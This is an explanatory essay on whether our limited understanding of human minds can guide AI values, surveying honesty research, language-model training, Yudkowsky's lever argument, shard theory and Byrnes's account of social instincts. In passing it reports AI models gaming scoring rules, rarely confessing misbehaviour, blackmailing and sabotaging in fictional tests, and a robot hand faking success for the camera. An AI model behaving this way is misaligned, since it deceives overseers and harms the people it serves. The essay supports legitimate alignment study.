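# Can human psychology guide the values of an AI when we understand our own minds so poorly?

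## What it would take to guide an AI by what we know of human minds

AI alignment research tries to give AI systems goals and values that people can live with. Many of its proposals borrow from human life. Some researchers would raise an AI roughly as parents raise a child, some would copy whatever process leads people to care about things, and some would have it infer what people want from their behavior. All of these proposals rely on some understanding of human minds, and a common objection is that we don't have much. How serious this objection is depends on what a developer would need to know.

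Suppose she wants an AI to be honest when nobody is checking. *Claude's Constitution*, a public description of the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, rules out even white lies, such as telling someone that you love a present you dislike. Anthropic also wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is observing. Current models fall well short on the closely related habit of admitting misbehaviour. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models a channel for reporting their own misbehaviour, such as flattering a user or gaming the rule that scored their work. When using the channel was optional, the models reported themselves in only about 16% of the cases that called for it.

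So the developer looks for something that already has the trait. The obvious candidate is an honest person, though people are an imperfect pattern to copy. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* reviews experiments in which participants rolled dice, reported the result, and earned more for some numbers than for others, knowing that nobody else could see the roll. They lied, but only modestly, with around 2.5% claiming the top payoff whatever they had rolled. The review attributes this restraint to people wanting to keep up an image of themselves as honest cooperators. An AI that copied this pattern exactly would shade the truth whenever it could do so plausibly.

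Still, some people are honest in private, and the developer asks how they came to be so. She might be asking for a list of what honest people value, such as telling the truth, keeping promises and not profiting from other people's mistakes, which she could turn straight into rules or training material. Alignment researchers seldom write such a list. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences (such as which of two answers someone picks) as a stand-in for values, and 91% name no particular group of people whose values the AI should follow. These figures are rough, because the annotators agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defines values at all.

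A list of values also leaves out how someone came to hold them. Two shop assistants may both put honesty first and mean it, one because he would be ashamed to cheat a customer, the other because he has always worked under a camera. They will behave alike only as long as the camera works. They differ in their value formation, the process by which a learning system comes to care about particular things. A developer who worries about how an AI behaves when unobserved needs an account of that process more than she needs the list.

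Or she might want a method of upbringing, such as what to praise, what to forbid, and which stories to tell. A method can work even if the people using it don't know why. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, proposes caregivers as a model for alignment, because they already bring up autonomous beings who take on our values and can still revise them. Caregivers, Gopnik writes, "somehow accomplish the task". We don't know how, and a method tried only on children may depend on traits that all children have and AIs lack. Anthropic also makes the comparison with parents, but notes that it has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and a commercial incentive that may affect which traits it brings out.

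### Three kinds of ignorance

When people complain that we do not understand our own minds, they group together several gaps in knowledge that are less related than they seem.

One difficulty is that people may not know their own motives. When the shop assistant is asked why he handed back the extra banknote, he draws on his self-model, which is what a person (or an AI) represents about its own dispositions, states and reasons. He may be introspecting, which means reporting an inner state or process by access to it, without inferring it from his outward behaviour. If that gives him an advantage over an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence, he has privileged access. Or he may be confabulating, which means sincerely giving an explanation that does not match what caused his behaviour. Gopnik would rather write her column than scroll through bad news, and scrolling makes her miserable,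 but she finds it irresistible. She asks how a computer could work out what people really want when they do not know themselves.

Psychologists can study minds from outside, with experiments on many people, but they still lack a causal theory of motivation and morality, and some of their findings about honesty have not held up. In 2012 a group of researchers reported that people fill in tax and insurance forms more truthfully if they sign a statement of truthfulness at the top instead of the bottom. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports five related experiments and a large direct replication, none of which found the effect. Five of the seven researchers had also written the 2012 paper. Honesty oaths have a small effect. Across the studies in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, people who took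 an oath cheated less by about an eighth of a standard deviation (d = −0.13), a considerably smaller effect than earlier reviews had suggested, and in one study the oath made people cheat more. People's first impulses also seem to vary. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* cites earlier work in which people with a strong moral identity were honest by intuition, while people with a weak one leaned towards cheating. Researchers know of a fair number of effects but cannot yet reliably say when one of them will appear.

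People also disagree about what is morally right, and no experiment on cheating can settle that. Many kind people tell white lies and would defend them, but Anthropic does not want Claude to tell any. The company describes the theory of ethics as unresolved and hopes Claude can act well without resolving it, as people do.

Narrowing one of these gaps need not narrow the others. A psychologist with a perfect causal theory of cheating could predict every reported die roll without knowing whether a white lie is wrong. Her subjects could also remain as mistaken about their own reasons as before, since she can compare groups without relying on self-reports. If philosophers agreed that white lies are wrong, parents would know no more about how to raise a truthful child. The gaps are partly connected, because researchers who rely on questionnaires inherit people's errors about themselves. But showing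 that people confabulate does not show that science cannot explain moral motivation, still less that nobody can tell right from wrong.

### How a language model gets its dispositions

How developers build an AI affects where they could use knowledge of human minds. These systems are mostly language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to act as assistants.

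In the first stage of training, the network receives the opening of a document, such as a novel, a forum thread or a piece of code, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal settings so that it predicts the continuation better. Nobody gives the network a theory of psychology, but Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that it needs some understanding of psychology to predict well. Their example is a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he is after the same job. To continue the story well, the network has to represent what each of them wants and believes. On their account, the network thus learns to simulate a large cast of characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to.

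That later training is post-training, which follows training on text prediction and shapes a language model's behaviour and character. Developers often combine several methods. The simplest is to train the network to imitate sample conversations in which the assistant behaves as it should. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried this on a model that resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in 22% of runs of fictional test scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant giving good ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. This fits a teacher's hunch that pupils apply a lesson more widely when they are given reasons as well as examples, but it doesn't show whether the network learned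 from the reasons in anything like the way a pupil would.

Developers can also guide an AI through feedback. According to RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, they turned to this method because people find many objectives easy to judge but hard to write down exactly. Most of us can pick the better of two backflips, though few could define a good one. Raters therefore compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward function (a rule that scores actions or outcomes) to the raters' choices, and further training pushes the network towards answers that score well. Models of human choice combine a reward function, which represents what a person wants, with a planner, the rational or biased process that turns those wants into actions. A rater may pick the more flattering answer because she wants flattery or because she is tired, and her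 click looks the same either way. Inferring values from behaviour therefore involves at least some assumption about the planner.

Developers also train on written principles. Kutasov and colleagues had a Claude model redraft training answers with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view, and they trained other models on documents about the constitution. In the constitution, Anthropic mostly chose to cultivate judgement rather than set rules, partly because training a narrow behaviour can affect a model's behaviour more broadly. A model that learns always to recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help, might become one that cares more about covering itself than about the person.

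Psychological reasoning seems most useful for forecasting that kind of spread. Researchers have found that a model trained to slip insecure code into its answers to ordinary requests may later express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This wider effect does not appear if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the model to a child, who learns to be a bully if she is praised for bullying but learns to act if she is praised for playing a bully in the school play. On this view, the effect of training depends on what sort of character the rewarded behaviour implies, which parents and teachers have practice in judging.

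Developers can also read and edit a neural network's internal workings in more detail than anyone can read or edit a child's brain. Interpretability research explains a network's behaviour from these workings, including its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Marks and colleagues cite work in which researchers found internal patterns that are active when human characters in a text are sycophantic or secretive. Injecting those patterns into the activations produced the same conduct in the assistant. Other tools now translate activations into ordinary language. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a different method, in which the same network, in a separate role, learns to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour, and researchers check its answers against what the assistant does.

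### How good a model of the mind has to be

A developer needs a model of the mind to choose examples, interpret a rater's clicks or guess how a lesson will generalize. Here a model means an account of what causes a mind's choices that can be used to predict them in new situations. (In "language model", the word means the network itself.) The account can be explicit or implicit, and parents have one without ever putting it into words. People who disagree about whether our models of the mind are hopeless or serviceable are often applying different standards.

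The strictest standard is completeness, which requires a model to include everything that affects what the mind does. Marks and colleagues ask whether their own account is complete, so that someone who fully understood the Assistant's traits, beliefs and goals would never be surprised by what the AI did. They do not know. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter presentation of the same idea, adds that longer and more intensive post-training might make future systems less like characters, so an account that fits today's assistants might not fit later ones. Even so, Marks and colleagues have found their account useful for several years.

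An incomplete model of human psychology can still be predictive if it gets new cases right, including cases unlike those that suggested it. The idea that people protect an honest self-image does this fairly well. It implies that if a group of people each roll a die in private and report the result, the group will cheat a little and few will cheat as much as they could, even if it can't identify who will cheat.

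"Good enough for this purpose" is a different standard, because it depends on the job and on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a kindergarten teacher may want a child to admit to a small misdeed. In *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) left five- and six-year-olds alone with a toy, told them not to peek, read each child a story and then asked whether they had looked. All of them had looked. After a story unrelated to honesty, 3 of 36 confessed. After a story about a boy who is praised for admitting that he picked his uncle's flowers, 13 of 36 did. After a story about a boy whose father punishes him for lying, 5 confessed, and the difference between that result and the one for the unrelated story could easily be due to chance.

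The teacher can use this finding tomorrow without a theory of conscience. She needs only the rough knowledge that a story in which honesty goes well helps more than one in which lying goes badly. Even that knowledge is patchy. Nearly two-thirds of the children who heard the better story still lied, a similar experiment in Romania found no benefit, and one in Singapore found a benefit only in children younger than these. The teacher can tolerate this because a story that fails takes only a few minutes and she will see the child again in the morning. A developer whose system talks with millions of people has less room for error, and may not find out that the lesson failed if the system can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

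The debate over whether such limited knowledge of human minds can guide an AI's values has four main positions. Sceptics hold that people understand their own motivation and morality so poorly that anything an AI developer borrows from human psychology rests on guesses. Others reply that human beings are still the best evidence of how a mind comes to have good values. A third position is that an AI can learn values from what people do, say and judge, without anyone first having a theory of how the mind works. Finally, some researchers expect the AI's own mind to be easier to study than ours, so that developers could check its values directly and rely less on comparisons with people.

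## The case that people understand themselves too poorly to be a guide

The sceptical position is easiest to assess as an argument in steps:

1. People lack reliable models of their own motivation and morality.
2. Guiding an AI by analogy with human development requires knowing which causes do the work in that development.
3. An AI lacks some of those causes, and we cannot say which of the missing ones matter.
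4. So a developer cannot rely on the analogy.

The conclusion is only that developers can't rely on human psychology to guide an AI's values. An AI brought up like a child might still turn out well, but its developer would have no good reason to expect that.

Opponents object at different points. Researchers who regard human beings as the best available evidence mostly reject premise 3. They accept that an AI has no hormones or childhood, but they think it can share the causes that matter most, such as learning from reward and experience. Those who want an AI to learn values from what people do, say and judge reject premise 2, because a system can learn a pattern that its developers cannot explain. People who would rather study the AI's own mind can accept all four steps, because a developer who can inspect the AI needs the analogy less. The usual objection to premise 1 is that it describes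 today's psychology and may not stay true.

### What people cannot say about their own values

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, defend something close to premise 1. They imagine a genie that will return in fifty years, take whatever moral principles you give it, and enforce them to the letter throughout the universe. If you ask it to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. If you ask it to satisfy people's desires, it might find it easier to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground, partly because our preferences contradict one another. Muehlhauser and Helm also draw on moral psychology and the neuroscience of choice, and they quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1984, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous," although people like to think they know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it.

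The genie thought experiment is good evidence that we cannot write our values down, but weaker evidence that we have no grasp of them. It works only if readers see at once that a planet of contented people lying on the ground would be a disaster. But a developer can recognise a bad outcome, or a decent person, without knowing what made that person decent, and premise 1 is mainly about that gap in knowledge. Experiments in which people explain their own choices bear on the premise more directly.

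In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) share the worry about psychology but want to repair the field. They consider an AI that starts with a rough, uncertain picture of what people value and refines it by watching what people do. A more accurate starting picture would let the AI learn from fewer examples, giving it fewer chances to do harm while it learns if it is already acting in the world. They would draw this picture from neuroscience and psychology. One rough version divides human values into what we share with other mammals, what human cognition adds, and what several thousand years of culture have added. But many published findings in such fields have failed to replicate, and an AI that starts from a false finding could go wrong from the start.

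They propose to remedy this by looking for "linchpin" results, whose confirmation would make researchers much more confident in a whole body of work, and repeating those studies first. Where theories conflict, they want to identify the disputes most worth settling. One candidate is the dispute over emotions, which some researchers think come from programs that evolution has conserved and others think people largely construct through social inference. A developer who wanted an AI to have something like compassion would probably build quite different things depending on which view is right.

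Sarma and colleagues therefore agree with the sceptics about the current evidence, but they want to rebuild it and then use it. They point out that the Center for Open Science, which organises large replication projects, has done this kind of work with modest resources. Their proposal is brief, though, and leaves open which studies to include and who would coordinate the effort.

A more accurate psychology could also give us reason to doubt our values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, ask what follows if we learn where our values came from. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have grounds for it. Some philosophers think our moral beliefs are in the same position, because natural selection favoured attitudes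 that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were correct. Dale and Saad call such arguments extremely controversial, and some of them concern only particular values, such as our attachment to retribution. Even so, a developer who correctly understood how people acquire a value would still have to decide whether it was worth passing on to an AI.

### The lever and the machinery

The idea of raising an AI like a child goes back at least to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) take up his suggestion of a "child AI" that starts out knowing little and learns from its surroundings what its makers want it to know. (They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can handle environments its designers did not foresee.) They stress the AI's experience as well as its design.

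The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already attacked plans of this kind in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). He retells a second-hand account of an old science-fiction show in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialise and pass through asteroids. Their captain decides that a lever on the bridge must make the ship dematerialise, so he prises it off and takes it to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In reality the lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it.

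Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake because they can see the lever move, while the machinery is hidden and stays the same. Parents can see that some families are kind and others harsh, and that the children turn out differently. They never see anyone bring up a child who lacks a human brain, so they have little chance to notice how much the brain contributes.

Yudkowsky then gives an example from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything that an animal with a permanent thick coat needs, plus a way to sense the cold and grow the coat in response. Someone who puts the animal in the cold and watches its fur grow may credit the cold and overlook the more complicated design the animal inherited. A child's response to kindness is conditional in the same way. People tend to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred, which Yudkowsky attributes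 to natural selection for life in tribes.

This inherited response also involves more than copying. Children who grow up hearing a mix of half-formed languages turn it into a language with a proper grammar. Many abused children become decent adults, and Soviet indoctrination failed to produce the selfless workers the authorities wanted.

Giving an AI loving and occasionally strict parents therefore copies the treatment that activates a human child's inherited machinery, but not the machinery itself. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe. If loving parents raised it, it might learn a good deal about parents, but it would still want paperclips. A developer cannot easily add the machinery, because in people it is the messy result of millions of years of trial and error. Yudkowsky argues that if she doesn't know how to make an AI kind outright,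 she certainly doesn't know how to do the harder job of making one that becomes kind in response to a kind upbringing.

This is a convincing argument that upbringing alone is not enough. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in human homes from birth, with affection and firm limits. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes notes in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (last revised January 2026) that such stories often end with somebody losing a limb.

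It is less clear how far this applies to today's AI systems. In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured programmers having to write an AI's emotional responses line by line, but a language model's responses come from training on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people who return kindness for kindness. Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the chips, the learning algorithm and the design of the network. A contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* says that a network that has learned only to predict human text will by default show about as wide a range of kindness as people do on the internet. If this is right, training may already have supplied much of the machinery that the lever needs.

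A reply posted under *Nature < Nurture for AIs* objects that an environment is not training data until someone specifies a rule for how situations turn into rewards or penalties. A language model's first such rule is to predict the next piece of text, which is not how children learn to be kind. A language model might respond to some of the same levers as a child but not to others, and the lever argument gives no way to tell which.

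### Kindness as an accident of ancestry

Half a year later, Yudkowsky described part of the mechanism in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009). He distinguishes empathy, predicting another mind by making your own brain imitate it, from sympathy, hurting when the other person hurts. The only thing our ancestors had that was complex enough to model another person's brain was their own. Once they were imitating someone else's pain, they could easily come to feel some of it, and this was useful because someone who winces when his friends wince will avoid making them angry. An AI needs none of this, because it can build a separate model of a person, as an engineer might model a bridge, without taking on any of that person's pain.

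*Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the argument to neural networks. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, does not start with a brain like the ones the network has to predict. A network cannot work out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own, because it has no toes and no nerves that signal pain. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people who expect human traits in an AI to someone who knows only living arms and expects a robot's arm to be soft and full of blood.

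Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness depends on further accidents. Friendship, family affection and romantic love blurred into a general goodwill because our ancestors needed allies before they could work out by explicit reasoning whom to help. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might have helped relatives in proportion to kinship and felt nothing for anyone else. Cultural accidents mattered too. Yudkowsky and Soares think the belief that all souls are equal before God helped to end most slavery, and they doubt that people would have ended it without that belief. The same upbringing or history would affect a different kind of mind differently.

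Niceness presumably helped our ancestors form alliances. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares suggests that a mind could do this in other ways, such as by keeping a reputation for honesty or making its thinking easy for others to read. Even a mind that did take on some of its partners' goals might differ from ours in how fully it adopted them, how patient it was, or what it counted as cheating. It might also change its values after examining them. Soares imagines an AI whose niceness operates only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. A person who noticed a similar gap in himself might try to care about distant strangers too, but the AI might remove the inconsistency by dropping niceness altogether.

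According to premise 1, we lack reliable models of how people become moral, yet the sceptics support premise 3 with such a model. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a guess and expect the truth to be more complicated. If the guess is wrong, kindness might come from something less peculiar to primates, such as the advantages of dealing repeatedly with the same partners, and an AI might acquire it in a similar way. Soares answers that human minds must work in some specific way, whatever it is, and that minds built in most other ways would learn something relevantly different.

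That is a good reason to doubt that kindness will appear in an AI by itself, but it doesn't establish how similar to us an AI has to be. An AI that learns from human writing, under developers who are trying to make it kind, seems to start much closer to us than an arbitrary alien would. Yudkowsky and Soares would disagree. They think universal kindness is much more likely to turn up in an alien society than to arise spontaneously in an AI trained on artificial problems and on predicting human text. Since nobody has data on aliens, the comparison mainly reflects how little they think training on human text matters.

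### Decency within human limits

Even if psychologists could explain exactly what makes people decent, their account would still describe beings of roughly equal strength who tire, age and need one another. The treasurer of a tennis club may be honest by character, but she also has an annual audit, friends on the committee, and no way to steal more than the club owns. The account could be right about every treasurer and still fail for an agent that thinks a thousand times faster, can copy itself and needs nobody's goodwill. Power often corrupts people who gain a great deal of it, which is a partial preview of the problem. Soares warns that a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a slightly different way, which nobody would know to guard against.

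Byrnes considers two ways to argue that an AI with brain-like algorithms and a copy of human social instincts would be safe. The easy argument is that the AI falls within the human range in every respect, so whatever holds for people holds for it. The hard argument requires working out how instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, which would fill a textbook that nobody has written, and then designing the AI accordingly. He thinks developers will need the hard argument because the AI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and neuroscientists may at best identify the fifth of the circuitry that accounts for most of our social behaviour. Developers could also give the AI ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a skull.

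Some researchers doubt that greater intelligence would give an AI better values. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may be more moral than we are, and cited as partial evidence the lower crime rate among people with high IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human brains and societies that might explain the pattern. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and good aims even among people. He considers both the mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley brilliant, but he detests Shockley, while Noether was, as far as he can tell, a good person.

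Human limits and the company of other people also cause some of our wrongdoing. People have gone along with atrocities because they feared for their families or did not want to fall out with their peers, and an AI might have neither motive. A mind without those limits and that company could therefore behave better than people in some ways and worse in others. This helps the sceptics, who need only show that even a correct psychology of people would leave it uncertain how such a mind would behave.

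### Do parents need a theory?

Premise 2, that guiding a mind requires knowing which causes shape it, looks like the weakest step. A great many parents have brought up decent children without that knowledge.

The sceptic replies that parents don't need to know how their methods work because a child's brain is already built to respond to them, and whatever those methods depend on is mostly the same from one child to the next. Doctors have likewise long given people paracetamol for fever, although pharmacologists still debate how it works. Decades of treating people with it did not reveal that a single tablet can kill a cat, whose liver cannot break the drug down safely.

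Byrnes adds that parents may achieve less than they think. They often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives at home, but the grown child moves to a distant city and adopts whatever habits and beliefs fit better there. He expects much the same of a brain-like AI that keeps learning after its release. Its built-in drives and the world around it would matter more than its upbringing. He accepts that childhood has some effect, since people from very different cultures differ in their ideas of a good life, and he mentions the terrible case of Romania's orphanages. He thinks a loving family would probably work for an AI if someone had first worked out the human social instincts and installed them.

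The reply about ready-built brains is good, but premise 2 is still too strong as it stands. A vet can find out that paracetamol harms cats by running a trial on cats, without understanding the chemistry. A developer can also test a method on the AI. Kutasov and colleagues did this when they added ethical reasons to their training examples and found that the model misbehaved much less often. So premise 2 should be that guiding an AI by analogy requires either knowing which causes produce the result or testing the borrowed method on the AI itself. This version is hard to deny, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that human development can suggest methods to try but gives a developer little reason to trust the outcome before she has checked it.

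Checking also requires someone to recognise a good outcome. In *Raising good robots* (2017), the philosopher Regina Rini compares the moral education of machines to parenting, but she expects their natures to remain different from ours however closely we try to shape them. She imagines robots that protect sofas as carefully as we protect babies and give reasons that make no sense to us. The Go program AlphaGo baffled experts with a move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, but it went on to win, so people could tell that it had played well. Morality has no agreed score, so although a developer can easily check whether an AI has lied about a file it deleted, she may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar moral judgement is an insight or a fault. Rini thinks that people who still had the power to shut down robots with such judgements would almost certainly do so in either case.

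## The case for learning from how people come to have values

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think alignment researchers give up on the human example too early. In 2022 Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Pope was a doctoral student in computer science. They argued that people are the only general intelligences anyone has observed, and that people come to care about friends and dogs, and some of them about creatures much weaker than themselves. Something in their brains and lives caused this, whether or not anyone knows what. A researcher who wonders how a mind could come to care about anything can therefore study how it happened in people.

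Turner illustrates this with a toy problem that alignment researchers had posed to avoid the vagueness of human values. The task is to specify a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond can be defined precisely by its carbon atoms and their bonds, but the problem is still very hard. The AI might revise its physics until the definition no longer fitted anything in its picture of the world, or it might tamper with the sensors that count the diamonds. Turner used to attack such problems by inventing schemes for idealised machines. He now compares this to telling a friend who has lost a phone to try a particular latitude and longitude. He would rather start with the many people who already care about diamonds, because some process led each of them to care.

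One critic replied that nobody values diamond as a chemist defines it, and that marketing created much of the desire. The objection is fair, and Turner came to think the precise definition was a distraction. A woman who treasures her diamond engagement ring does not want to make as much diamond as possible. People are evidence that a mind can care about real things in an ordinary, limited way, which is probably closer to what a developer wants from an AI.

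Turner also imagines an alien who says its people solved the alignment problem. They built computers out of protein and trained them with fairly crude reward signals, and some of the computers ended up with human values. The alien has forgotten the details and can't promise that the method works for greater intelligence, but it leaves a few billion of the computers behind for inspection. These computers represent humans. Turner thinks that, after such a visit, many alignment researchers should make it their top priority to find out how the aliens did it.

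The sceptics doubt that human decency would survive a large gap in power, and the way humans treat animals gives them some support. Turner and Pope reply that people vary widely. Some give up meat and cheese for the sake of animals that can do nothing for them in return, and researchers can study what made those people different. A supporter added that a developer needs to produce only one agent that cares about weaker beings, so a minority of humans is enough to learn from. But no vegan has ever had the power that a very capable AI might have, and it would be unethical to give someone that power as an experiment.

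### What the birds showed

Turner and Pope dispute the claim that human kindness would not survive in a much more capable mind. They point out that no bird can lift a ton, yet the aerodynamic principles that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft that lift far more. To know that kindness would not survive, they argue, you would need a causal account of how people form values that is detailed enough to predict new cases. Nobody has such an account. The same ignorance rules out easy optimism, and Turner refuses to argue that because things turn out tolerably well with people and dogs, they will turn out well with something slightly cleverer than people.

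The history of flight only partly supports the comparison. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* describes birds as terrible models for human flight and argues that designers who followed them too closely often held aircraft back. But Wilbur Wright concluded from watching birds that they roll to one side by changing the angle of their wingtips, and he and his brother decided that an aircraft should bank into a turn in the same way. There is some dispute about how much the brothers learned from birds. At most, they took a principle from them and found their own way to apply it when Wilbur idly twisted a long cardboard box in their bicycle shop.

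Our poor understanding of the human mind is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know that a machine could never acquire human kindness, but it also supports the more modest claim that a developer cannot rely on human psychology. Similarly, an engineer in 1890 had no grounds for saying that heavy machines would never fly, but she did not know enough to offer passengers a flight.

Turner and Pope also answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who trace kindness to accidents of our ancestry that no AI will share. They argue that evolution shaped a learning process that builds each person's values from her experiences, rather than installing the values directly. A developer who understood this process would not have to repeat the history that produced it, just as the Wright brothers did not have to breed birds. How much this helps depends on what the learning process contains. If it is mostly general-purpose,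 developers may already have something like it. But if it includes a lot of special equipment for living among other people, Yudkowsky's point about the lever still applies, because an AI without that equipment may not develop the same values from the same experiences.

### How a child might come to value a friend

Turner and Pope's shard theory explains human values mainly through general-purpose learning. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI alignment, described it as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Its central idea, as summarised in CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), is that a value is an influence on someone's decisions, built up by past rewards and active in particular contexts. Each such influence is called a shard.

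The theory begins with a limit on what genes can do. Because a child builds her picture of the world from experience, her genes cannot specify in advance where in her brain the concept of a friend, or of death, will end up. Turner and Pope infer that genes cannot directly wire her to love her friends or fear death. But genes can supply a general learning process and some crude rewards tied to the senses, such as the taste of sugar.

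Suppose a four-year-old called Maya tells a joke to a boy called Leo in the sandpit, and he smiles. The smile activates her brain's reward system. A process called credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the reward, which were to go over to Leo and to tell him a joke. The next time she sees him, she is a little more likely to have those thoughts and act on them. After many such afternoons, the effect spreads to related situations, such as hearing his name or seeing his coat. Maya now has a friendship shard, which affects her choices when something brings Leo to mind but has little effect at other times, such as when she is putting on her shoes.

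So far she might care only about his smile. But as her picture of the world grows, it comes to include a boy who still exists when she is not looking and who is sad when the others leave him out. Her friendship shard makes her more likely to choose plans that go well for that boy. If there is one carton of juice left, another shard, formed by juice she has enjoyed before, pushes her to drink it herself, and what she does depends on how strongly each shard influences her at that moment. If she were offered a button that would make Leo miserable while convincing her that he was happy, she would foresee his misery when she thought about pressing it, so her friendship shard would weigh against it. The theory thus tries to explain how someone who learned from rewards can end up wanting something other than rewards.

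If values form like this, a developer could teach an AI to value friendship without defining it, by choosing which rewards the AI receives and in which situations. She would have far more control over both than any parent has. Critics reply that rewards can also teach pretence. Maya can win approval by looking as if she is sharing, and in one case a robot hand trained on human feedback placed itself in front of the camera so that it seemed to have picked up an object.

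Defenders of shard theory answer that, if the theory is right, training by something like feedback is the only process known to have produced human values, so anyone who thinks it cannot work for AIs should explain what is different about people. Critics can point to at least two possible differences. The people around a child are cleverer than she is, or later about as clever, and they often catch her when she pretends. She may also have inherited social drives that do more to shape her values than the crude rewards in the theory.

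Shard theory has little direct evidence behind it. ErisApprentice (2024) compared it in *Shard Theory* with what psychologists and neuroscientists know about learning. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less tied to particular situations. For example, a girl who decides she is too old to tell tales might change how she behaves with everyone at once. Even sympathetic readers have asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether a neuron can move from one shard to another. Without answers, it is hard to say what experiment would count against the theory. Other critics say that most of what is true in it was already in the neuroscience literature under different names, or that it leaves too little room for genetic differences between people.

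### The inborn part

Steven Byrnes, who expects a brain-like AI's built-in drives to matter more than its upbringing, has been trying since 2019 to work out how human social drives operate. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out more or less random and learns over a person's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify. These circuits provide the inborn drives, such as the one that makes eating pleasant when you are hungry, and act roughly as a reward function.

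Byrnes accepts that genes cannot specify where the brain will store a learned concept. He describes what the cortex learns as a huge set of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Yet if Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute, you feel something at once, so a learned concept must have reached the inborn circuits. Turner and Pope treat the limit on what genes can specify as a reason to expect little inborn social machinery, while Byrnes treats it as an engineering problem that evolution somehow solved.

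His proposed solution starts with crude detectors in the brainstem. Some react to things that scuttle like spiders, including harmless centipedes. Others react to faces, voices and a human walk, and any of these three cues switches on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of another person." A learning process, mainly in the striatum and amygdala, then links this signal to the concepts that tend to accompany it. Eventually Maya only has to think about Leo to switch it on.

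Byrnes suggests that when the signal comes on, Maya's brain briefly stops attending to what her own body is feeling. The part of her cortex that usually represents her own feelings now settles on distress, the feeling that best fits the sight of Leo crying. Other cells, which learned from her own past distress to send a distress signal to the steering subsystem, send it again. But because the other-person signal is also on, the inborn circuits respond to this distress as Leo's, and the whole process takes a fraction of a second.

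How Maya then feels depends on whether the steering subsystem classifies Leo as a friend or an enemy. If he is a friend, his distress feels bad to her and his pleasure feels good, which is the beginning of compassion. If he is an enemy, the effect reverses and she feels spite. The response is also stronger when more seems to be at stake, so people tend to react more to their boss's mood than to a neighbour's, even if they like both equally.

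Byrnes explains the wish for approval by the same circuit. Maya's circuit is especially active when Leo turns to face her, meets her eye or says hello, and at those moments he is usually thinking about her. So she learns to want him to feel good about her, as well as to feel good in general. Byrnes thinks this wish is central to both status-seeking and following norms.

The shard-theory version of Maya's story doesn't explain why Leo's smile was rewarding. Byrnes offers an explanation, which also covers why she might hate to see the same smile on a boy who had just trampled her sandcastle. His account resembles Yudkowsky's suggestion that sympathy grew out of imitating other minds, but it requires less imitation, because Maya only has to associate Leo with a feeling and doesn't need to see things from his point of view.

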